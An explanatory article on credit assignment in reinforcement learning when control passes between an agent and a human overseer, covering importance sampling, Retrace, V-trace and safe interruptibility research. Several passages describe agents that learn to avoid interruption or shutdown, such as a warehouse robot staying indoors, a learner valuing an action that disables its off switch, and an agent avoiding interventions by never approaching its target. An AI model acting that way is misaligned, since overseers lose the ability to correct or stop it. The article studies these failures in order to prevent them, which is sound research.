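# Credit Assignment When Control Passes Between an AI Agent and a Human Overseer

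## What a handoff is and why it confuses the score

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. It arises in machine learning whenever a system acts many times before it receives feedback. The problem becomes harder when a person shares the work. A person often supervises a robot arm, a partly automated car or a software agent, and can take control and later give it back.

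The agent is the learning system, and the overseer is the person who watches it. A handoff is any change of control between them, in either direction. A takeover is a handoff from the agent to the overseer, and the actions the overseer then performs are a correction. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls an unbroken stretch under one controller a segment.

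### The ten-step episode

The following invented episode serves as a common test for the rival ways of assigning credit. A robot must insert a plug into a socket. It earns a reward of 1 if the plug goes in and 0 otherwise.

| Steps | In control | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Agent | Approaches the socket well | 0 |
| 4 | Agent | Tilts the plug | 0 |
| 5–6 | Agent | Keeps pushing the tilted plug | 0 |
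| 7–8 | Overseer | Takes over and straightens the plug | 0 |
| 9–10 | Agent | Inserts the plug | 1, at step 10 |

The episode has two handoffs and three segments. Real episodes can look similar. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes one in which a robot misses a mug, an operator corrects the motion by remote control, and the robot finishes the job once it has control again.

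### Reinforcement learning in plain terms

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical score instead of instructions. At each step the agent is in some state, which for the plug robot is roughly what its cameras and joint sensors report. It takes an action, such as moving the gripper slightly, which leads to a new state and a reward, a number that is higher when things go better. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, often with some randomness. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

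The return from a step is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. Many learners shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, so the return from step *t* is *r*<sub>t</sub> + γ*r*<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>t+2</sub> and so on. Without discounting, all ten steps of the plug episode have a return of 1.

A value function predicts returns. V(s) is the return to expect from state *s* if the current policy carries on from there, and Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action *a* and then carries on. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no discounting, both are simply chances of success. The advantage of an action is the difference between them:

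A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose that a robot working alone gets the plug in 8 times out of 10, and that its chance of success is still 0.8 when step 4 begins. Tilting the plug lowers that chance to 0.1, so the advantage of tilting is 0.1 − 0.8, or −0.7. (These figures, like the episode, are invented.) For a robot that has to work alone, a credit rule should give tilting a value close to −0.7, or at least a negative one.

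The learner has to estimate these values. It can wait for episodes to end and average their returns, or it can bootstrap. To bootstrap, it updates its estimate for each state after leaving it, moving the estimate toward *r* + γV(s′), the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Bootstrapping carries credit backwards a little at a time. If every estimate starts at 0, the learner updates once per step and every run repeats the same ten steps, the first run raises only the estimate for step 10. The second run is the first to raise the estimate for step 9, and the seventh is the first to raise the estimate for step 4.

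### Crediting every step with the outcome

Even without an overseer, many choices have to be judged by one result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this difficulty with Minsky's 1961 remark that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The simplest response is to credit every step with the final outcome.

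That rule is widely used. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) notes that two common training methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an episode the same advantage. Zhang considers this crude but workable when episodes are short. Agents that use tools produce long episodes, which averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software-engineering setup. Under such a rule, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

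The rule works at all because of averaging. Learners usually subtract their typical success rate from the outcome, so for the solo plug robot a success gives each step 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 and a failure gives each step −0.8. Episodes with a tilt succeed one time in ten. Over many of them, the average credit for tilting is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7

which is exactly the advantage. The rule misjudges plenty of steps in any one episode, but those errors cancel.

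With the overseer back in the ten-step episode, the plain form of the rule gives +1 to every step, so the tilt at step 4 and the futile pushing at steps 5 and 6 get as much credit as the careful approach. Discounting makes this slightly worse. With γ at 0.9, the tilt gets about 0.53 and the good move just before it gets about 0.48, because the tilt is nearer the reward.

If the robot instead drops the plug at step 10, the outcome is 0, below the usual rate, and the rule penalizes every step equally, including steps 7 and 8, where the overseer rescued the attempt. The rule therefore reinforces the mistakes that led to the takeover when an assisted attempt succeeds, and penalizes the overseer's corrections when it fails. Fang and colleagues describe both errors in training vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

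More data does not help. Suppose that with the overseer standing by, the plug goes in 9 times out of 10 whether or not the robot tilts it, because the overseer puts most tilted plugs right. A success is then worth +0.1 per step and a failure −0.9, and the average credit for tilting is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0

A learner could go through a million such episodes and get no signal to stop tilting plugs. The errors in credit were random when the robot worked alone, but with a reliable rescuer they are all in the same direction.

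### What a second controller changes

The 2023 survey covers only which action mattered, not which of several agents mattered. An episode with a handoff raises both questions at once, and they are hard to separate. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 13 people work with a robot arm on two tasks, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. The robot alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts, and people steering it alone succeeded in 34.5%. When the robot ran by itself and people could take over at will, 77.4% of attempts succeeded. That is well above the sum of the two solo rates, so one cannot divide the joint success according to what each party achieves alone. The solo rate for people probably understates their ability, since they worked from a webcam picture with a gamepad, but the gap is large.

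The timing of a takeover also depends on what the agent has been doing. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes the overseer with two functions: one gives the probability of stepping in based on the episode's recent history, and the other chooses the corrective actions. In its data, people tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. The same happens in the plug episode, where the overseer acts at step 7, after two steps of useless pushing and three steps after the error. Corrections therefore tend to begin from bad situations. Assisted episodes may fail more often than unassisted ones for this reason, even when the corrections are excellent.

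Bootstrapping can give the agent credit for work the overseer does after the handoff. The state at the start of step 7 has a high value because a person is about to straighten the plug. The update for step 6 uses that value, so it rates pushing as a good action, and later updates pass the credit back to the tilt. Teegavarapu and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave a bonus reward to corrections. They had to keep two separate value functions to stop the bonus from propagating back to the states before the takeover.

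Another question is whether the overseer will still be there after training. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated legged robots with an automatic recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region the designer has marked as safe. It defines J as the return the agent would earn alone, and J<sup>mix</sup> as the return the agent and the recovery controller earn together. Training episodes come only from the pair, so the learner observes J<sup>mix</sup> but never J directly. It can count how often the recovery controller steps in, but not how often the agent would stray if the controller didn't bring it back.

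For the plug robot, tilting has an advantage of −0.7 when the robot acts alone and 0 when the overseer is present. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the overseer will be there after training. Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the recovery controller stays on, so it is reasonable for them to improve J<sup>mix</sup>. For a robot that will work unsupervised in a house, the designer needs the −0.7 figure. Off-policy correction, which adjusts statistically for actions chosen by someone else, can help to estimate a return, but the designer still has to decide which return to estimate.

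This is also a reason to keep careful records. *Physical AI* recommends logging each segment, what triggered the takeover, the outcome, and both the action the robot proposed and the one it executed. On this view, an assisted success should stay labeled as assisted in the training data and the evaluation, even if the robot performed the last segment alone. The survey also recommends recording the purpose of each correction, since pulling an arm back from danger teaches something different from showing it how to finish the job.

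### Takeover, blending and veto

A takeover is one of three common ways for a person to intervene. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) returns to a distinction from Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea robots. The human and the computer are active at different times in traded control and at the same time in shared control. A takeover is traded control, and the paper's own definition of shared control excludes it. Abbink and colleagues think trading may be better when the operator has enough time to get back into the task, since the operator can safely attend to something else until then.

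Blending is sharing in the strict sense. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) defines shared autonomy as control that combines the user's input with the robot's own actions to reach the user's goal. Usage is loose, however, and Zhou and colleagues put takeover under the same name. One formula covers both in their system:

executed motion = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

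The robot's share of control, α, is 1 when the person's command is practically zero. When the person moves the stick, takeover sets α to 0 and equal blending sets it to 0.5. On the real arm, equal blending succeeded in 64.3% of attempts, compared with 77.4% for takeover. In simulation, equal blending succeeded in 44.0%, no better than people steering alone, compared with 65.5% for takeover. One of the simulated tasks required a long movement directly against the robot's own, which suits equal blending poorly.

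Blending the agent's and the person's commands makes credit harder to assign in one respect, because the executed motion can be one that neither proposed. Both contribute to every step where the person is active, whereas the log of a takeover shows which of them controlled each step.

With a veto, the overseer judges each action before it takes effect. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on agents learning Atari games. A person watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training. If the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe one to the game instead and replaced the reward with a penalty. A classifier trained on those decisions then took over the blocking. The scheme prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner it cut deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001.

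A veto blames a single action, so there is little to apportion if that action is the real mistake. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. They point out that when an agent loses a point in Pong, the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. In the plug episode, an overseer who vetoed the pushing at step 5 would penalize the pushing but not the tilt. From here on, the main subject is takeover, where blame has to be divided across whole segments, though the log at least records who was in control of each.

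### Two purposes of credit

People assign credit for two purposes, and a rule that suits one may be useless for the other. The first purpose is to improve the agent. Here, credit is used to make an action more or less likely, and a rule is judged by whether the agent performs better afterwards. Fairness is irrelevant to this purpose. A training rule that gives steps 7 and 8 no score does not wrong the overseer, because nobody is adjusting the overseer's policy.

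The second purpose is to decide who is responsible for harm. Suppose the overseer bends a pin while straightening the plug, and the socket later catches fire. A blank score for steps 7 and 8 would not be a defence. Investigators would consider what the overseer could see and how much time they had to act. They might also consider the role of an employer who had one person watching six robots, or a manufacturer who knew about the tilting. The employer and the manufacturer took none of the ten steps, so no training rule gives them a score.

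## The case for training the agent to ignore takeovers

One way to keep a takeover from distorting the score is to train the agent as if nobody will ever take over again. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) developed the theory of this approach, which newspapers called Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) described that nickname as misleading, because anyone can install an off switch and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

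Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Carrying has the higher reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, and the robot gets a reward of 0. The average reward for going out to carry a box is then only 0.5, so a robot that learns from its rewards will stay inside and sort.

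Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and that human interventions have biased what the robot learns from it in a way the designer did not want. They want the robot to learn what it would have learned without the interventions.

### Interruptions as part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong leave the task unchanged and treat the interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. The record then looks as if the robot had chosen to stop carrying boxes. Carrying a box still leads to a reward of 1, and a suitable learner can find this out even if interruptions often keep it from carrying one. If the rain were instead treated as part of the task, the robot would have a 50% chance of ending up back inside with nothing whenever it went outside. Staying inside would then be the right answer, and a better learner would only reach it sooner.

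Their scheme has three parts:

- The interruption function, I(s), is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly state *s* calls for an interruption. It might be 1 at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal.
- The interruption policy, π<sup>INT</sup>, chooses the actions during an interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff.
- The cap, θ, also lies between 0 and 1, and the actual chance of an interruption is θ × I(s).

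If π is the agent's own policy, the combined policy picks action *a* in state *s* with probability

θI(s) × π<sup>INT</sup>(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a|s)

In the plug episode, I is 1 once the tilted plug is stuck, and π<sup>INT</sup> is the overseer's straightening. If θ is 0.9 and the robot's own policy would keep pushing, the combined policy straightens the plug 90% of the time and pushes the other 10%. People tend to step in when progress stalls, so a realistic I would depend on the last few steps as well as the current state. Orseau and Armstrong say that most of their results still hold in that case, because the change is to the policy and not the environment.

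An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the one that would be best without any further interruptions, however often people have interrupted it before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to which Armstrong also belonged, presented this as one part of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from one's operators. MIRI says such an agent tries neither to stop people from intervening nor to make them intervene.

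### The two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state task to prove that ordinary reward maximization does not have this property. In state 1, action *b* earns 0.9 and leads back to state 1, while action *a* earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, *a* also earns 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take *b*, which earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

| Plan, starting in state 1 | Value |
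|---|---|
| Always *a*, with no interruptions | 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 |
| Always *b*, which never reaches state 2 | 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 |
| Always *a*, with an interruption in state 2 at least half the time | less than 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75 |

The last figure is an upper limit because it includes only the first possible interruption and assumes full reward from the third step on. An agent that maximizes the reward it actually collects will therefore settle on *b*. It is then never interrupted, but it forgoes 0.2 compared with the plan its designer intended. More training does not shrink the gap, because *b* is the better plan for an agent that expects interruptions.

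### Two update rules on steps 6 and 7

Whether a learner falls into this trap can depend on a single term in its update. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ways to learn Q(s, a) by bootstrapping. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s′*, they make these updates:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

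The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target in square brackets. In Sarsa, *a′* is the action taken next, whoever chose it. Q-learning instead uses the highest-valued action in the next state, whether or not anyone takes it. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning it can learn the best policy while something else picks the actions.

Suppose that at step 7, with the plug tilted and stuck, the learner estimates a value of 0.1 for pushing more and 0.9 for straightening the plug, with no reward yet and no discounting. If the robot keeps pushing at step 7, Sarsa's target for the push at step 6 is 0.1. If the overseer takes over and straightens the plug, the target for the same push is 0.9, so the mistaken push gets credit for the overseer's correction. If the overseer switches the robot off, which has a value of 0, the target is 0, and the robot learns to avoid whatever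 comes before a shutdown, as in the warehouse problem.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change. Their "Safe Sarsa" draws *a′* from the agent's own policy, even if the overseer did something else. Suppose the robot's own policy would still push at step 7. (This can happen when the policy is a separate network that lags behind the value estimates, or when the robot is exploring.) The targets for step 6 are then:

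| What happens at step 7 | Sarsa | Safe Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps pushing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The overseer straightens the plug | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The overseer switches the robot off | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Only Sarsa's target depends on the takeover. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the exact correction that Sarsa needs:

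αγ [Q(s′, agent's own action) − Q(s′, overseer's action)]

With α at 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.9), or −0.4. If the estimate for pushing at step 6 was 0.1, the rescue raises it to 0.5, and the correction, which Q-learning does not need, returns it to 0.1.

Q-learning, however, gives the push a high score. It rates step 6 at 0.9 because the best next action, straightening, would probably save the attempt. This is fair to a robot that can straighten a plug and will do so once it has learned to. By the same logic, the tilt at step 4 only delays such a robot if its chance of success is 0.9 with or without a tilt. If straightening needs a human hand, it is not among the robot's actions, and the best remaining action is worth 0.1. The tilt then has an advantage of −0.7, as it does for the robot working alone. So the score Q-learning gives the mistake depends on whether the robot could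 have done the overseer's part itself, not on whether an overseer was there.

At step 7 the overseer straightens, and both rules update the value of that action. The overseer keeps straightening at step 8, which is also the best action there, so both rules use the same target. A Q-learner can therefore learn from a correction even though it ignores that someone else made it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible, given enough exploration, and that Sarsa is not. In the two-state task, Sarsa settles on *b*. Policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, adjust the policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes a set of small test environments, says that these methods are not safely interruptible either, but that a simple modification can sometimes fix such learners. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all policy-gradient methods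 can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the Q-learning result to any override of an agent's actions, and noted that an agent trained this way will also fail to avoid damage to itself.

### Why interruption cannot be certain during learning

The proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If the overseer always steps in when the plug sticks, the robot never acts in that state and never learns where its own actions there would lead. The cap θ prevents this. It must stay below 1 while the agent learns, although it may approach 1 over time.

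The chance that the agent obeys an interruption also has to approach 1 slowly. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the chance that the agent ignores an interruption on its *n*th visit to a state and the chance that it tries a random action are each proportional to 1/√n, so the chance of both together is proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent never stops trying each action. If both chances shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², whose sum is finite, and the guarantee would no longer hold. With a constant of proportionality of 1, the agent ignores 10% of interruptions on the hundredth visit to a state and 1% on the ten-thousandth. Under a second schedule, which depends on the total number of steps, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps.

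The theory is awkward to apply to an emergency stop because it requires a button that sometimes fails. Orseau and Armstrong define θ as the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, and θ has to stay below 1. When a person physically takes hold of a robot arm, the arm can't override them, so the overseer would sometimes have to refrain from stepping in. That is easy to arrange when the robot is putting a plug into a socket, but too dangerous when it is at the edge of a cliff.

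Orseau and Armstrong asked whether the chance of interruption could rise faster. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* partly answers this for learners that wait until an episode ends and then weight its return by how likely the agent's own policy was to produce it. Such a learner converges if its chance of following its own policy in a given state is 1/log(n) in the *n*th episode. If the chance falls as fast as 1/(n log n), the learner may never converge, even though every possible episode keeps recurring, because the rare uninterrupted episode then has a weight of n log n and outweighs all the others.

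The other assumptions are also strict, since the task must have finitely many states and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible damage. To show that the idea does not depend on these assumptions, Orseau and Armstrong also consider an ideal agent that learns to behave well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. With slight changes, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense that its average loss from having been interrupted approaches zero over time. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent is bound to resist being shut down.

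### Several learners at once

Making each agent safely interruptible is not enough when several of them learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the car in front and Bob behind him, unable to pass. The cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore earns the most reward by following too closely, despite the small penalty. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely. A method that corrects only for interruptions of Bob's car would not prevent this, because Bob never touched his own controls.

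The original definition also fails here, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other car is learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with two conditions, which they call dynamic safe interruptibility. First, interruptions must not stop the agents from exploring indefinitely. Second, given the current estimates, the state and the action, an update to an agent's values must not depend on how likely interruptions are. Sarsa fails the second condition because its update uses a next action drawn from the interrupted policy.

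Q-learning passes if each agent sees the others' actions and learns values for their joint actions, but fails if each agent tracks only its own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent also prefers 1 when it isn't interrupted. When the first agent plays 0, it is rewarded only if the second agent is not interrupted and picks 0 while exploring at random. This has probability (1 − θ) × ε/2, where θ is the probability of interruption and ε is the rate of random exploration. As θ rises, the first agent learns a lower value for 0, although the rules of the game have not changed.

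Their remedy is to signal to every agent, at each step, whether any agent has been interrupted, and to drop the steps with interruptions from the training data. A company with one person watching six robots could do this from its logs.

Dropping data is risky in general, however. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short note that Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives a case where it backfires. Without interruptions, action *a* is worth γ/3 and action *b* is worth γ/2, so *b* is better. If an interruption occurs whenever *a* leads to a certain state, and the designer deletes each of those episodes, *a* looks to be worth 2γ/3 in the remaining data. The agent then switches to *a* and gets interrupted more often. The plug robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the overseer rescues nine out of ten tilted plugs and the tenth goes in unaided. Deleting the nine rescues leaves only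 the successful attempt, so tilting appears to work every time.

El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this because they remove single steps, and because the chance of an interruption in their model depends on the state and the chosen action, not on the action's outcome. Their model doesn't cover an overseer who waits to see whether the plug goes in.

### What the agent fails to learn

The main objection to ignoring takeovers is that people usually take over for a reason, and the agent never learns what it was. Orseau and Armstrong use the warehouse robot to argue for ignoring takeovers, but it also illustrates this objection. A person who goes out in the rain to fetch a robot presumably wants to keep it dry, which the reward function doesn't account for. If the reward function is correct, as they assume, the agent can't learn anything more from a takeover about what to aim for, but if the function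 leaves something out, the takeover may be the only sign of it. A plug robot that is rewarded for insertion and not penalized for scratching the socket will keep scratching sockets when it works alone, however often the overseer has pulled it away.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) centers on the information in a person's decision to switch a robot off. The robot is unsure how much an action is worth to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +1 and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6, because a person who knows the true value will allow the good action and block the bad one. The robot keeps its off switch because the person's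 choice is informative. If the choice were random, waiting for it would be worth at most 0.2, and the robot would have no reason to prefer it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent that doesn't treat being switched off as evidence against its own estimates will probably have an incentive to avoid the switch or to press it.

They nevertheless call the two lines of work complementary. They ask when the best policy leaves the off switch alone, whereas Orseau and Armstrong ask when using the switch does not disturb learning. Their argument also depends on a competent overseer. They point out that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. The less takeovers have to do with the agent's mistakes, the better it is to ignore them. An agent that pays attention to takeovers can also learn the wrong lesson. In *The Geometry of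 Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), one agent avoided interventions by never approaching the ground it was supposed to land on.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) raises the separate problem that safe interruptibility works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signal. The guarantee does depend on treating the interruption as a change of policy. If the agent's model instead includes "switched off" as a state in which no reward ever arrives, Q-learning will give that state a low value and therefore give a high value to an action that disables the switch. A robot with a camera pointed at its operator's hand could plausibly learn such a model.

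Even with a correct reward, how much an agent can learn from a takeover depends on the type of learner. Value-based learners can make good use of the overseer's actions. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the overseer of an off-policy learner and kept the overridden steps in the training data. On two small grid tasks, the language model wrote an optimal set of rules at the start, and the learner converged almost at once. The paper also proves that the learner still reaches the best policy if the agent and overseer together do at least as well as the agent alone from every state.

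Policy-gradient learners are at a greater disadvantage. As Ma and colleagues note, these methods typically mask the gradient at overridden steps, so those steps don't change the policy. For the plug robot, steps 7 and 8 would drop out of training. The more reliably the overseer steps in when a plug sticks, the less practice the robot gets with stuck plugs.

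## The case for reweighting episodes by who acted

Training with an overseer records what the agent and overseer achieve together, but the designer may need to know how the agent would do alone. Importance sampling is a statistical technique for estimating this from the shared record. It weights each episode by how likely the agent was to produce it without help, so an episode that depended on the overseer counts for little.

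### The importance ratio

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, set out several ways to use the technique in reinforcement learning. They distinguish the behavior policy, which chose the actions in the data, from the target policy, whose value the learner wants to know. In an episode with a takeover, the target policy is the agent's own, π, and the behavior policy, b, belongs to whoever had control. The importance ratio of an action is

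π(a|s) / b(a|s)

The ratio is 1 at steps where the agent acts and the overseer does not consider stepping in. An episode's weight is the product of its ratios.

Suppose the plug robot would have chosen the overseer's actions at steps 7 and 8 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and the overseer chose each with probability 0.8. Dividing the robot's probabilities by the overseer's gives ratios of 0.125 and 0.25. The episode's weight is their product, about 0.03, so the rescued attempt counts as about 3% of a success.

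Other episodes offset this. If pushing is the only alternative at step 7, the robot would push with probability 0.9 and the overseer with probability 0.2, so an episode in which the overseer pushes has a ratio of 4.5 at that step. The average ratio is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1.

To value a single action, Precup and colleagues weight the return that followed it by the ratios of the later actions only, since the action itself is given. The ten-step episode then yields these samples:

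| Steps | Return | Weight | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1 | 0.125 × 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8–10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tilt at step 4 gets 0.03 instead of the 1 it gets when every step shares the outcome. The careful approach at steps 1 to 3 also gets 0.03, but this doesn't lastingly lower its estimated value, because each figure is one sample in an average and a good approach gets its value from the episodes that the robot finishes unaided.

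Weighting the whole return can shrink rewards unnecessarily when they arrive before the end of an episode. If the robot also earned 0.2 for reaching the socket at step 3, the episode's weight would reduce that reward to 0.006, although the overseer played no part in earning it. The per-decision version, which Precup and colleagues introduced, multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it arrives, so the 0.2 is unchanged. Both versions are correct on average. They agree in the plug episode as defined because its only reward comes at the end.

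The main drawback is variance. With the probabilities given for step 7, the average squared ratio is 0.8 × 0.125² + 0.2 × 4.5², or about 4.06. If the overseer held control for ten such steps, the average squared weight would be 4.06 to the tenth power, about 1.2 million, while the average weight would still be 1. Almost every episode would then have a weight near zero, and a very rare one would determine the estimate. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that the variance of whole-episode weighting grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Under some conditions the variance of the per-decision version grows only polynomially, but that version can't help when the only reward comes at the end.

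A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. A huge weight then appears in the denominator too. This makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias, which vanishes as data accumulates.

### Capping the ratio

Retrace and V-trace limit the variance by capping the ratios. Both learn from prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between the value a learner expected at one step and the reward plus the value it estimates at the next step. Both methods carry each error back to earlier steps, multiplying it by a capped ratio for every step it crosses.

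Retrace, from Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, uses the factor

λ × min(1, π(a|s) / b(a|s))

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer picks. No factor exceeds 1, so the product can't explode. Munos and colleagues prove that the estimates still converge to the agent's own values however different the two policies are. This works because the prediction error at each step already averages over what the agent would do next, using the agent's own probabilities.

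The cap therefore slows learning without making it incorrect. In the plug episode both ratios are below 1, so with λ at 1 Retrace passes 3% of an error at step 10 back to the tilt, just as uncapped weighting would. The rest of the information has to reach the tilt through bootstrapping, one step at a time. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) points out that a cut is also permanent. If the ratio were 0.125 at step 7 and 4 at step 8, the true product would be 0.5, but Retrace would still use 0.125.

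V-trace comes from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, a system in which many machines gather experience using slightly outdated copies of one policy. It has two caps. The cap on the factors that carry errors backwards affects only how fast the learner converges. The cap on the ratio that multiplies each error itself, ρ̄, changes the answer. With a finite ρ̄, V-trace converges to the value of a policy somewhere between the agent's and the behavior policy, one that picks each action in proportion to

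min(ρ̄ × b(a|s), π(a|s))

To see the size of the bias, suppose the rescue is a single choice at step 7, where straightening always succeeds and pushing always fails. The robot alone succeeds with probability 0.1 and the overseer with probability 0.8.

| Cap ρ̄ | Success rate V-trace converges to |
|---|---|
| 4.5 or more | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| close to 0 | 0.80 |

When the ratios are capped at 1, the estimate of what the robot can do with a stuck plug more than triples. If the behavior policy is an old copy of the agent, the ratios stay near 1 and the bias is small. But an overseer steps in to do something the agent wouldn't, so the bias is likely to be much larger here than in the setting Espeholt and colleagues had in mind.

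V-trace does let a policy-gradient learner learn from the overseer's steps. It multiplies the policy update by the same capped ratio, so straightening at step 7 still adjusts the policy at an eighth of the usual strength, whereas masking the step would remove that adjustment.

### A log of 100 attempts

The same idea can be applied to who had control, without looking at individual actions. Suppose a log contains 100 attempts. In 60, the robot stays out of trouble, and 57 of those succeed. In the other 40, the robot gets into trouble. The overseer takes over in 30 of these, chosen at random, and 29 succeed. The robot continues alone in the remaining 10, and 2 succeed.

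The robot alone would succeed in about 57 of the 60 easy attempts and in 20% of the 40 hard ones, which makes 65 out of 100. Here is what different ways of counting give:

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every success | 88 / 100 | 88% |
| Drop the takeovers | 59 / 70 | 84% |
| Count takeovers as failures | 59 / 100 | 59% |
| Weight the 10 unassisted hard attempts by 4 | (57 + 4 × 2) / 100 | 65% |

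Once the robot was in trouble, it had a 1 in 4 chance of being left alone, so each unassisted attempt in which it got into trouble counts as four. The takeovers get a weight of 0, on the assumption that the robot could never have done what the overseer did. Dropping the takeovers without reweighting underrepresents hard attempts, because it discards three quarters of them and none of the easy ones.

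This result depends heavily on the overseer choosing at random which attempts to leave alone. Zhang gives two conditions for drawing causal conclusions about credit from logs. One of them, exchangeability, requires that, among attempts in the same state, the choice to step in is unrelated to how the attempt would have gone otherwise. Suppose instead that the overseer is good at judging which hard attempts the robot can complete alone, and leaves alone the 10 that look likely to succeed. Of the 8 hard attempts the robot would have completed alone, 6 might be among those 10. Weighting by 4 then gives (57 + 24) / 100, or 81%, which overstates how well the robot performs alone.

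Zhang's other condition, positivity, requires that both choices had some chance of happening. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) makes the matching assumption about actions, that the behavior policy has some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. An overseer who takes over in all 40 hard attempts violates positivity and leaves no unassisted hard attempt to weight. The log is then compatible with any solo success rate from 57%, if the robot never recovers, to 97%, if it always does.

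Coming close to this limit is nearly as bad. If the overseer steps in on 39 of the 40 attempts, the one remaining attempt has a weight of 40. The estimate is 97% if that attempt succeeds and 57% if it fails. If the attempt has a 20% chance of success, the estimate averages exactly 65%, but any single estimate is either 8 points below that or 32 points above it.

Where it is safe, the designer can fix both problems by having the overseer sometimes hold back at random, as Orseau and Armstrong's scheme requires. The designer then also knows the probability of a takeover, which the log alone doesn't contain.

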